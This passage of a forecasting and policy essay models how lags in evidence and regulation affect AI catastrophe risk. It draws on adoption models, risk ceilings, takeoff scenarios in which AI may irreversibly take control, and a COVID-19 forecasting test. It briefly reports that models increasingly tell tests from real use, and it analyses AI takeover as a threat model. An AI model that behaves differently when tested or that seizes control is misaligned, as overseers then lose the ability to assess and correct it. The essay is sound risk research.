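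In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) makes what society learns depend on how widely it adopts AI. A regulator chooses the level of adoption in the first of two periods, from none to full, and chooses again in the second. If AI is harmful, the probability of discovering this in the first period equals the level of adoption. The regulator therefore learns nothing if there is no adoption, and learns for certain whether AI is harmful if adoption is full.

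Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, harmful AI causes damage of 4, and the second period counts 90 percent as much as the first. A regulator who ignored learning would adopt AI only if the probability of harm was below 25 percent. But full adoption is still worthwhile at 30 percent. It has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period and an expected gain of 0.63 in the second, because the regulator will continue only if AI has turned out to be harmless.

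The following table shows the best level of adoption in the first period. It comes from maximizing the payoffs in Gans directly, because some formulas in the January 2024 draft do not match those payoffs.

| Probability that AI is harmful | Best adoption if reversible | Best adoption if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 69% |
| 25% | 100% | 50% |
| 28% | 100% | 42% |
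| 35% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% |

When adoption is irreversible, the regulator cannot stop the use that revealed the harm, but can still use the information to decide whether to expand. Limited adoption can therefore be the best choice. At 20 percent, a regulator who accounts for learning adopts more slowly than one who ignores it, but at 28 percent, only the regulator who accounts for learning adopts at all.

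Regulators can learn from use only if someone notices the harm. At a 35 percent probability of harm, full reversible adoption is worthwhile only if the regulator has a more than 80 percent chance of discovering existing harm. The policy therefore requires incident reporting. Even with reporting, use does not reveal the danger of a system that behaves well until it can do serious damage.

Gans mainly considers harms such as misinformation, job losses and cyberattacks, and the argument for faster adoption is much weaker for catastrophes. If the damage is 1,000 times the benefit instead of four times, full adoption is worthwhile only when the probability of harm is below about 0.2 percent. Gans also assumes that society can correct its mistake in the second period, which extinction would prevent. With catastrophic risks, society can learn from using AI only through smaller incidents.

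### A speed limit that adapts to the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow information to depend on both how far a company has scaled up a technology and how much time has passed. Detecting some harms requires both scale and time. Suppose a product injures one user in 10,000, but only after a year. A trial with 1,000 people would probably miss the injury however long it lasted, and even with a million users, no injuries would appear in the first month.

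In the model, the company can increase the technology's scale but never reduce it. The company knows at least as much about the danger as the regulator does, and it may gain more than society if the technology succeeds or suffer less if the technology does harm. The regulator does not know exactly what the company knows or wants.

The solution is an adaptive cap on how far the company may scale up by a given date. To set the cap, the regulator works out how quickly it would expand the technology itself, using only its own information. It updates the cap as evidence arrives from use and from the passage of time. The company may expand up to the cap without penalty, or go more slowly if it chooses.

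This rule gives the best worst-case guarantee. If the company has no extra information, the regulator cannot do better than its own plan. If the company has information that makes even it want to hold back, its caution benefits society, because the irreversible step remains available later. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, with a finite number of technology levels, this is the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to replace later. This matters for AI because a government may be tempted to relax a limit once companies have invested heavily.

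Slower scaling can also give researchers and governments time to reduce the danger itself. The same kind of rule remains optimal when Koh and Sanguanmoo add this possibility. But their result assumes that the regulator can see how far the company has scaled up and that the company does not choose what evidence the regulator receives. If a company can hide its most capable systems or delay reports about them, the regulator may apply the optimal rule to incomplete or outdated information.

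The adoption and speed-limit models derive optimal policy and do not forecast what governments will do. A forecaster who used the 40-year adoption path as the expected government response would assume a regulator that knows the parameters, maximizes social welfare and can enforce its decisions. Acemoglu and Lensman find that private companies would generally adopt the technology faster than is best for society, because they bear only part of the damage. Their model and Gans's are more useful to a forecaster for deciding how to model the way evidence depends on time and use.

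### Whether to wait for evidence

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that governments may make strong evidence harder to get by demanding it before they regulate AI. They agree that evidence is essential to good policy, but object to a standard of proof so high that governments systematically neglect some risks.

Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is not a representative sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to disclose, and much research on AI depends on the industry. Researchers also find it easier to document harms that are simple to measure or have happened before. A government that waits for conclusive evidence will therefore learn more about familiar harms than unprecedented ones. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay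 regulation.

Officials who wait for a set number of reported incidents take longer to act when reporting is poor. The problem is circular when the rule they are postponing would produce evidence. For example, a lack of incident reports delays a rule that would make reporting mandatory.

Casper and colleagues therefore want regulation to begin by helping people identify and study risks. Their 15 proposed goals include model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. These measures raise the detection probability or shorten the observation lag, and a government can adopt them without first agreeing on how large the risk is.

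The opposing argument is that governments should wait for demonstrated harm before regulating, because earlier rules may address the wrong problem and prevent real benefits. Gans points out that several studies already show productivity gains from AI, especially among less experienced workers, while many of the feared harms remain uncertain. He adds that even the prospect of regulation can discourage innovation, citing research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after an extension of product liability became possible. If society learns about AI mainly by using it, early restrictions also reduce the evidence about whether they were necessary.

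This argument is strongest when harm appears early, people can trace it to AI, and a government can still reverse it, and weakest for a catastrophe that gives little warning. The implant example also involves the threat of expensive lawsuits, so it is weak evidence of what a duty to report incidents would do. Reporting rules take staff time and risk exposing security weaknesses, but they leave companies free to deploy the systems that society might learn from.

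The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, calls the choice of when to act on AI risk an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report explains that better testing alone may not resolve the dilemma, because pre-deployment test results do not reliably predict how a system will behave in the real world, and it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from actual use.

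Officials can still decide without conclusive evidence by comparing what a measure costs with the harm it is likely to prevent. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent half of a possible $100 billion loss. It is worthwhile if the probability of that loss is above 2 percent. These estimates may be wrong, so when evidence is weak, it is safer to adopt measures that officials can easily reverse. For example, a temporary reporting requirement can expire if companies report no problems, provided that officials have checked whether the companies reported what they found.

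## How far a forecast's conclusions depend on lag and noise

A forecaster cannot tell why a government acted late from the date of the action alone. Evidence may have reached officials late, or they may have adjusted their beliefs too little in response. They may have tolerated more risk than the forecaster assumed, needed a long time to implement a measure, or refused to act regardless of what they believed. In the running example, where the monthly hazard starts at 0.01 percent and doubles every six months, each of the following settings alone delays action from month 20 to month 32.

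| Cause of the delay | Setting that delays action to month 32 | Dated data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Late evidence | Every report takes 12 months to arrive | When each incident happened and when the decision-maker first heard of it |
| Low gain | Each quarter, officials close a fifth of the gap between their estimate of the log hazard and the evidence | The same officials' estimates before and after each report |
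| High threshold | Officials act at 0.4 percent a month instead of 0.1 percent | Their estimates at each decision, including decisions not to act |
| Response lag | A measure takes 12 months to have any effect | The dates of the decision, the final rule and its first enforcement |
| Unwillingness | Officials perceive 0.1 percent at month 20 but refuse to act until an election at month 32 | Thresholds they committed to beforehand, and what had changed when they finally acted |

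Statisticians call this an identification problem, because several sets of parameters fit the data equally well. The choice between them matters because their predictions differ once conditions change. If the hazard began to double every three months, officials with a 12-month lag would act when it reached 16 times their threshold instead of four times, while officials with a high threshold and no lag would still act at 0.4 percent. Faster incident reporting would help the officials with the lag but not the others.

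The records of the Medicare breach separate some of these causes. The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and the prime minister announced it five days later, so most of the delay at that level came from late evidence. The records do not explain why Services Australia rated the breach as low-impact. Its staff may have seen little danger in it, or seen some danger and thought it too small to pass on. To tell which, a researcher would need estimates of the danger that staff wrote down at the time, both before and after reading OpenAI's email, because people looking back on a decision may remember beliefs that justify it.

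Researchers also need to know when officials considered a measure and rejected it. If officials act at a perceived risk of 0.3 percent, their threshold is at most 0.3 percent. Only a decision not to act can show that their threshold is above the risk they perceived at the time.

Unwillingness is the hardest cause to detect, because an official who would never act behaves like one with an extremely high threshold for acting. Events that change only one cause can help tell the causes apart. An election can change who decides without changing the evidence, and a leak can bring evidence forward without changing the danger. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025, and the change of president explains that decision better than any fall in the danger does.

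### Counting regulations

New AI rules are easy to count and date, but they may not reliably measure how much danger officials perceive. A 2026 analysis combined worldwide news coverage and Google search data with a hand-coded list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, regulatory events rose from 0.15 to 1.00 a month. If every event stood for the same amount of perceived danger, officials would have become almost seven times as worried. But the same period had the most positive sustained news coverage of AI and the largest jump in search interest, so governments may have regulated AI because it had become prominent or strategically important.

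The volume of news did not help predict regulatory events once the analysis accounted for search interest. The tests could not establish whether public attention, as measured by searches, led to regulation or whether attention, news and regulation all rose together as new products appeared.

The speed of regulation has similar problems as a measure of perceived risk. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT about four months after its launch, while China's rules on generative AI took effect after about eight and a half months. Italian officials had not necessarily perceived more danger, since they could use an existing privacy law. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT's launch, so the lag is negative if the launch counts as the evidence. Such dates can help estimate the response lag if other records show when officials decided to act. Counting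 regulations gives a labeling rule for AI images the same weight as a ban on training a dangerous model, though they reflect very different levels of concern.

### The ratio of lag to doubling time

With a fixed lag L and a doubling time D, the actual hazard when decision-makers act is 2^(L/D) times the threshold. The next table uses a 12-month lag and four doubling times, with the same starting hazard and threshold as the running example.

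| Doubling time | Lag divided by doubling time | Hazard at action as a multiple of the threshold | Probability of catastrophe by then, no lag | Probability of catastrophe by then, 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | 8 | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| 12 months | 1 | 2 | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| 24 months | 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.1% | 4.4% |

The probabilities in the last column are similar, although the lag has very different effects. When the hazard doubles every 24 months, it takes almost seven years to reach the threshold, and most of the risk builds up during that time, so the lag raises the risk by less than half. When the hazard doubles every four months, the lag multiplies the risk almost ninefold.

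Noise adds to the average risk even when decision-makers are as likely to overestimate the hazard as to underestimate it. Suppose the hazard doubles every six months, the lag is 12 months, and decision-makers perceive either twice or half of what the evidence indicates. They act at a probability of 1.6 or 6.6 percent, which averages 4.1 percent, compared with 3.3 percent without noise. If they are off by a factor of four, the average is 6.8 percent. Acting late adds more risk than acting early by the same amount of time removes, so a forecaster who uses only the typical perception will underestimate the risk.

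The doubling time in these formulas is the hazard's doubling time. Forecasters have much better data on the growth of AI capabilities and computing power, but these can grow at a different rate from the hazard. Suppose a capability measure doubles every four months. If the hazard is proportional to the square root of that measure, it doubles every eight months and grows by a factor of 2.8 during a 12-month lag. If the hazard is proportional to the measure itself, it grows by a factor of 8 over the same lag, and if it is proportional to the square, by a factor of 64. Better safeguards could also slow or reverse the hazard's growth while capabilities keep rising.

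### An 18-month takeoff

In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, gives an example with a much higher hazard. It considers takeoff, the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the example, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability that AI irreversibly takes control. The group chose these numbers for illustration and is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making such systems safe.

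A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.39. If the hazard were constant, it would be 0.077 a month. The probability of a takeover before any response would then be 21 percent after a delay of three months, 37 percent after six and 60 percent after 12.

A constant hazard probably exaggerates the early risk, and the AI Futures Project notes that the early stages of takeoff may be less dangerous than the later ones. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the same 18 months and 75 percent but lets the hazard rise with capability:

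hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × growth of F per month] × exp(−S).

F is the capability of the best system, from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end. The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a system of that capability in use, which accumulates each month. The second term is the danger of each further step in capability. S, the stock of safety knowledge, lowers both.

In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months and better systems speed up research. Capability therefore takes 15 months to get halfway to its final level and only three more to cover the rest. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in those last three months. Over the full 18 months, the hazard rate rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month. (A hazard rate can exceed 1; at a constant 1.20, the probability of catastrophe within a month would be about 70 percent.) The formulas imply that the hazard rate's doubling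 time falls from six months at the start to about two weeks at the end.

The next table shows how this affects a late response. Its last column assumes the response is a 12-month pause during which the developer moves its capability research budget to safety research. Development then continues along the same path. The figures follow from Gan's equations.

| Month of takeoff when the response begins | Risk so far, constant hazard | Risk so far, rising hazard | Total risk with a 12-month pause, rising hazard |
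|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| 3 | 21% | 2% | 17% |
| 6 | 37% | 4% | 19% |
| 12 | 60% | 15% | 31% |
| 15 | 69% | 29% | 50% |
| 17 | 73% | 52% | 81% |

When the hazard rises over time, starting the pause six months late adds only four percentage points to the total risk, but moving the start from month 12 to month 15 adds 19 points. A pause that begins after about month 16.7 raises the total risk above 75 percent, the level without a pause. By then, the existing system is so dangerous that using it for another year adds more risk than the new safety knowledge can remove from the little development that remains. A response that also took the existing system out of use would avoid this problem.

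Even a short observation lag can use up most of the time available to respond. Suppose decision-makers intend to act when the hazard reaches 0.049 a month. At full speed, this happens at month 13.1, and the probability that a catastrophe has occurred by then is 18 percent. With a three-month lag, they act at month 16.1, when the hazard has almost quadrupled and the probability has risen to 39 percent. With a five-month lag, takeoff is over before they learn that the hazard has reached their threshold. In the running example, the same three-month lag raised the probability of catastrophe only from 0.8 to 1.1 percent.

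### Risk ceilings

The AI Futures Project proposes several ways to slow AI development, and considers a maximum risk threshold the best if governments can implement it well. Each company would have to keep the existential risk it creates below a limit, such as 1 percent a month. In the example, this would reduce the probability of an AI takeover from 75 percent to around 40 percent.

Nobody can measure the hazard directly, so a ceiling applies to an estimate of it. Under the proposal, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. The assessors have to look ahead because a single failure could be irreversible. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that these judgments are subjective and that companies would press the assessors to find little risk. It also notes that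 an existing outside assessment by METR lacks the numerical risk estimates the proposal would require.

Under a ceiling on the hazard, a biased estimate does more lasting damage than a late one. Once the hazard holds steady at the ceiling, delay no longer makes estimates wrong, but any bias remains. Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. If the hazard stays at that level for a year, the probability of catastrophe is 45 percent. If the assessors perceive only half of the actual hazard, it can rise to 0.098 a month before they perceive it to be at the ceiling, and the probability over a year at that level is 69 percent.

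The ceiling also has to be achievable. In Gan's scenario, a rival would need about a year to catch up, so the regulator can delay development by at most 12 months and has 30 months in total. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, and reducing it to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes and gets all the computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the minimum is 17.2 months. If it is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy can bring the hazard down to the ceiling within 30 months.

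Under one policy that can keep both, the company uses all its computing power for safety research for a year, then repeats the original path of development a year late. Because it has much more computing power by then, it needs only an eighth of the total for capability research and can use the rest for safety. Gan finds that this works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that minimum, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. The policy does not rely on anyone noticing the danger in time, because the company starts safety research before the hazard is high. But the regulator needs a lower limit for the productivity of safety research in advance, and nobody has measured how much that research reduces the hazard.

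The time available for a response can also shrink while capabilities stand still. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that agree to pause development but might each secretly continue. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, because computing power has kept growing. In the example, the agreement stops being sustainable at about month 19, when the time needed to catch up falls below 6.9 months. The other country has to put its response into effect within this catch-up time, so a response lag that was short enough when the countries signed may be too long two years later.

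### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis shows how much a result changes when its inputs change. The simplest kind changes one input at a time and keeps the others at a baseline. Suppose the forecaster in the running example is unsure about three inputs. The observation lag may be 6 or 18 months, the doubling time may be 12 or 4 months, and decision-makers may perceive twice or half the hazard that the evidence indicates. The probability of catastrophe by the time they act is as follows.

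| Observation lag | Doubling time | They perceive twice the hazard | They perceive half the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| 6 months | 4 months | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 18 months | 12 months | 2.2% | 9.2% |
| 18 months | 4 months | 6.3% | 22.9% |

If the baseline is the first result, 1.0 percent, a longer lag alone raises it to 2.2 percent and underestimation alone raises it to 4.6 percent. Faster growth alone lowers it to 0.8 percent, because decision-makers reach their threshold sooner. All three changes together raise it to 22.9 percent. A forecaster who tested one input at a time would not expect this increase and might conclude that faster growth is harmless.

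A variance-based analysis changes all inputs together and calculates how much of the variation in the result each one explains. For a result Y and an input X, the share that X explains on its own is

Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y).

E[Y | X] is the average result for a given value of X. In the example, the four results with a six-month lag average 2.4 percent, and the four with an 18-month lag average 10.2 percent. The variance of these two averages is 15.1, compared with 46.6 for all eight results, so the lag on its own explains 32 percent of the variance. An input's total share also includes its interactions, meaning the variation that arises only when it changes together with other inputs.

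| Input | Share of variance on its own | Total share including interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Observation lag | 32% | 60% |
| Doubling time | 9% | 28% |
| Error in perceiving the hazard | 29% | 46% |

The total shares add up to more than 100 percent because an interaction counts toward every input involved. The doubling time explains little on its own but has a much larger total share, mainly because it determines how much a longer lag matters.

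The first column also helps set research priorities, because it shows how much the forecast's variance would fall, on average, if the forecaster learned each input exactly. In this example, learning the lag would narrow the forecast about as much as learning how accurately decision-makers perceive the hazard. The shares depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. If the lag could only be six or nine months, its share would be much smaller. The formulas also assume that the inputs are independent, but fast growth may coincide with poor perception if assessors cannot keep up with new systems.

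With more inputs, a forecaster would use a computer to draw thousands of combinations of their values. It helps to record both the probability of catastrophe and the best policy for each combination, because an input may change the probability a lot without changing which policy is better. In that case, a decision-maker has less reason to wait for a precise estimate of that input.

### Comparing model structures

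Varying a model's inputs, such as the length of a fixed lag, does not show how much its conclusions depend on its equations. In the running example, an average delay of 12 months gave a 2.0 to 3.3 percent probability of catastrophe before action, depending on the shape of the delay. A growing backlog of reports raised that probability to 8.2 percent. If people get used to the total number of incidents so far, they may never act.

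How the hazard changes over time can matter as much as the total probability of catastrophe. Gan treats a 75 percent probability of catastrophe during takeoff as the upper end of a range and also uses 25 percent. With a constant hazard, lowering the total from 75 to 25 percent reduces the risk in the first three months from 21 to 5 percent. Keeping the total at 75 percent but letting the hazard rise with capability reduces that risk to 2 percent. By 12 months, the two changes give similar risks of 17 and 15 percent.

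Gan also tests how policies perform under ten assumptions about safety research. The next table shows five of them. Each entry is how many percentage points a policy takes off the 75 percent probability of catastrophe, so a negative number means the policy makes catastrophe more likely. Every policy delays development by up to a year. Compute floors reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research. The model-age limit restricts AI research to older AI models.

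| Assumption about safety research | Compute floors | 12-month safety pause | Risk ceiling | Model-age limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 59 | 55 | 11 | 7 |
| A quarter as productive | 15 | 21 | −25 | −12 |
| Half of its knowledge carries over to the final system | 47 | 42 | −2 | 0 |
| Its output grows with computing power | 71 | 68 | 74 | 36 |
| A fifth of its computing power also advances capabilities | 59 | 49 | −24 | 7 |

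Compute floors and the safety pause lower the risk under all of these assumptions, but the ceiling can raise it. When safety research is weak, companies have to develop more slowly to stay under the ceiling, and a lower hazard that lasts for many more months can add up to more risk. In this comparison, companies comply with the ceiling by following a simple rule for slowing down, which is not the best possible way to comply.

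Even the direction of a result can depend on what the modeler holds constant. In the table, Gan adjusts the underlying danger so that full-speed development always carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, keeping the baseline ceiling then raises that risk by 6.6 percentage points. If Gan instead keeps the underlying danger fixed, less productive safety research raises the full-speed risk to 93.5 percent, and the same ceiling lowers it by 5.4 points.

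Changing the length of takeoff affects these comparisons less. When Gan doubles it to 36 months and adjusts the policies to match, almost all the comparisons keep their direction. The exception is the ceiling at half the assumed productivity, which then has almost no effect on the risk instead of raising it.

### When lag matters little

If the hazard doubles every ten years, a 12-month lag raises the hazard at the moment of action by only 7 percent. In that case, the forecaster can learn more by studying the level of the hazard or the threshold than by studying the lag.

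Lag also matters little when the response barely works. In the running example, if action removes all of the remaining hazard over five years, a 12-month delay raises the five-year probability of catastrophe from 0.8 to 3.3 percent. If action removes only a tenth of it, the same delay raises the probability from 55.0 to 55.1 percent. In the second case, a more effective response would help far more than a faster one.

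A prompt response can even be harmful. Gan considers a case where safety research produces no useful knowledge, so slowing development only keeps each dangerous system in use for longer. Compute floors then raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 points, and the model-age limit raises it by 16.8 points. The result depends on the assumption that the danger ends when takeoff does, and it leaves out other benefits of extra time, such as better security or laws.

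A safety law already in force slows AI development whether or not officials notice a rising hazard. The AI Futures Project, for example, suggests reserving 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Officials' perception matters again if such a law proves too weak or they consider repealing it. The law also restricts companies even if the danger turns out to be small.

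Faster or more accurate incident reporting also cannot help with catastrophes that come without earlier incidents, though other evidence might, such as research on how a model works internally. The forecaster should model these cases separately instead of giving them a very long lag, which would imply that evidence exists and will eventually arrive.

### A test with COVID-19 forecasts

Forecasters of COVID-19 deaths also had to decide whether to model people's response to danger. *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19* notes that only one of the forecasting models explicitly assumed that policy would change as the pandemic got worse. Leaving out the response can make forecasts too high. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* reports that several models based on transmission greatly overestimated the spread, likely because people and governments became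 more careful as conditions worsened, so exponential growth rarely lasted.

Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, tested whether modeling the response improves accuracy. They first compared 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths in 57 US locations, made by 61 models from April 2020 to March 2021. The forecasts were for one to 20 weeks ahead, and accuracy fell by an average of 8 percent with each additional week.

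For forecasts up to a few weeks ahead, models that fitted curves to past data did better than most models of disease transmission. Beyond four or five weeks, the order reversed. Transmission models that reset their estimates of current infections to match the latest data before each forecast were the most accurate group on average, at both short and long range. This comparison could not show what caused the differences, because the models differed in many ways.

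Rahmandad and colleagues therefore built a simple model of their own, called SEIRb, and removed one feature at a time. It divides the population into people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious, or recovered or dead. The rate of transmission falls as perceived risk rises:

transmission = β₀ × w / (1 + α × R)^γ.

Here β₀ is the basic rate of transmission, w is the effect of the weather, and R is the perceived risk. The parameters α and γ determine how strongly people respond. Perceived risk follows recent deaths per person with a first-order delay, which has one time constant for becoming alarmed and another for forgetting.

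The researchers fitted each version for 46 weekly starting dates and 53 locations, using only data available at the time, and forecast deaths up to 20 weeks ahead. This gave each version 46,116 forecasts to compare with actual deaths.

| Version of the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Complete | More accurate than the median of all the models; second most accurate individual model beyond five weeks |
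| Without the response to perceived risk | Much less accurate than the median and most individual models |
| Without resetting to current data | Less accurate for up to about eight weeks, with little difference after that |
| Without weather | Less accurate, especially at long range |

Including people's response to perceived risk improved accuracy more than any other feature. That response also helps explain why a forecast that deaths would stay at their latest level did better than many of the models. People slowed the spread by becoming more careful when deaths rose and sped it up again by relaxing when deaths fell, which kept new infections from growing or shrinking for long.

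Rahmandad and colleagues built SEIRb after the events it forecasts, so they may have benefited from hindsight, even though each version used only data from before the period it forecast. The epidemics in different states were also related, so the 46,116 comparisons are not fully independent. The test ended before vaccines and the Delta variant changed the pattern of deaths.

The test supports including a response to danger in models of AI risk. It is weaker evidence for the lag itself, because the researchers removed the whole response and did not test a version in which people respond immediately. A similar test for AI would have to use events frequent enough to count, such as monthly incidents. It could compare models with no response, an immediate response and a delayed response, using only the reports available on each forecast date.
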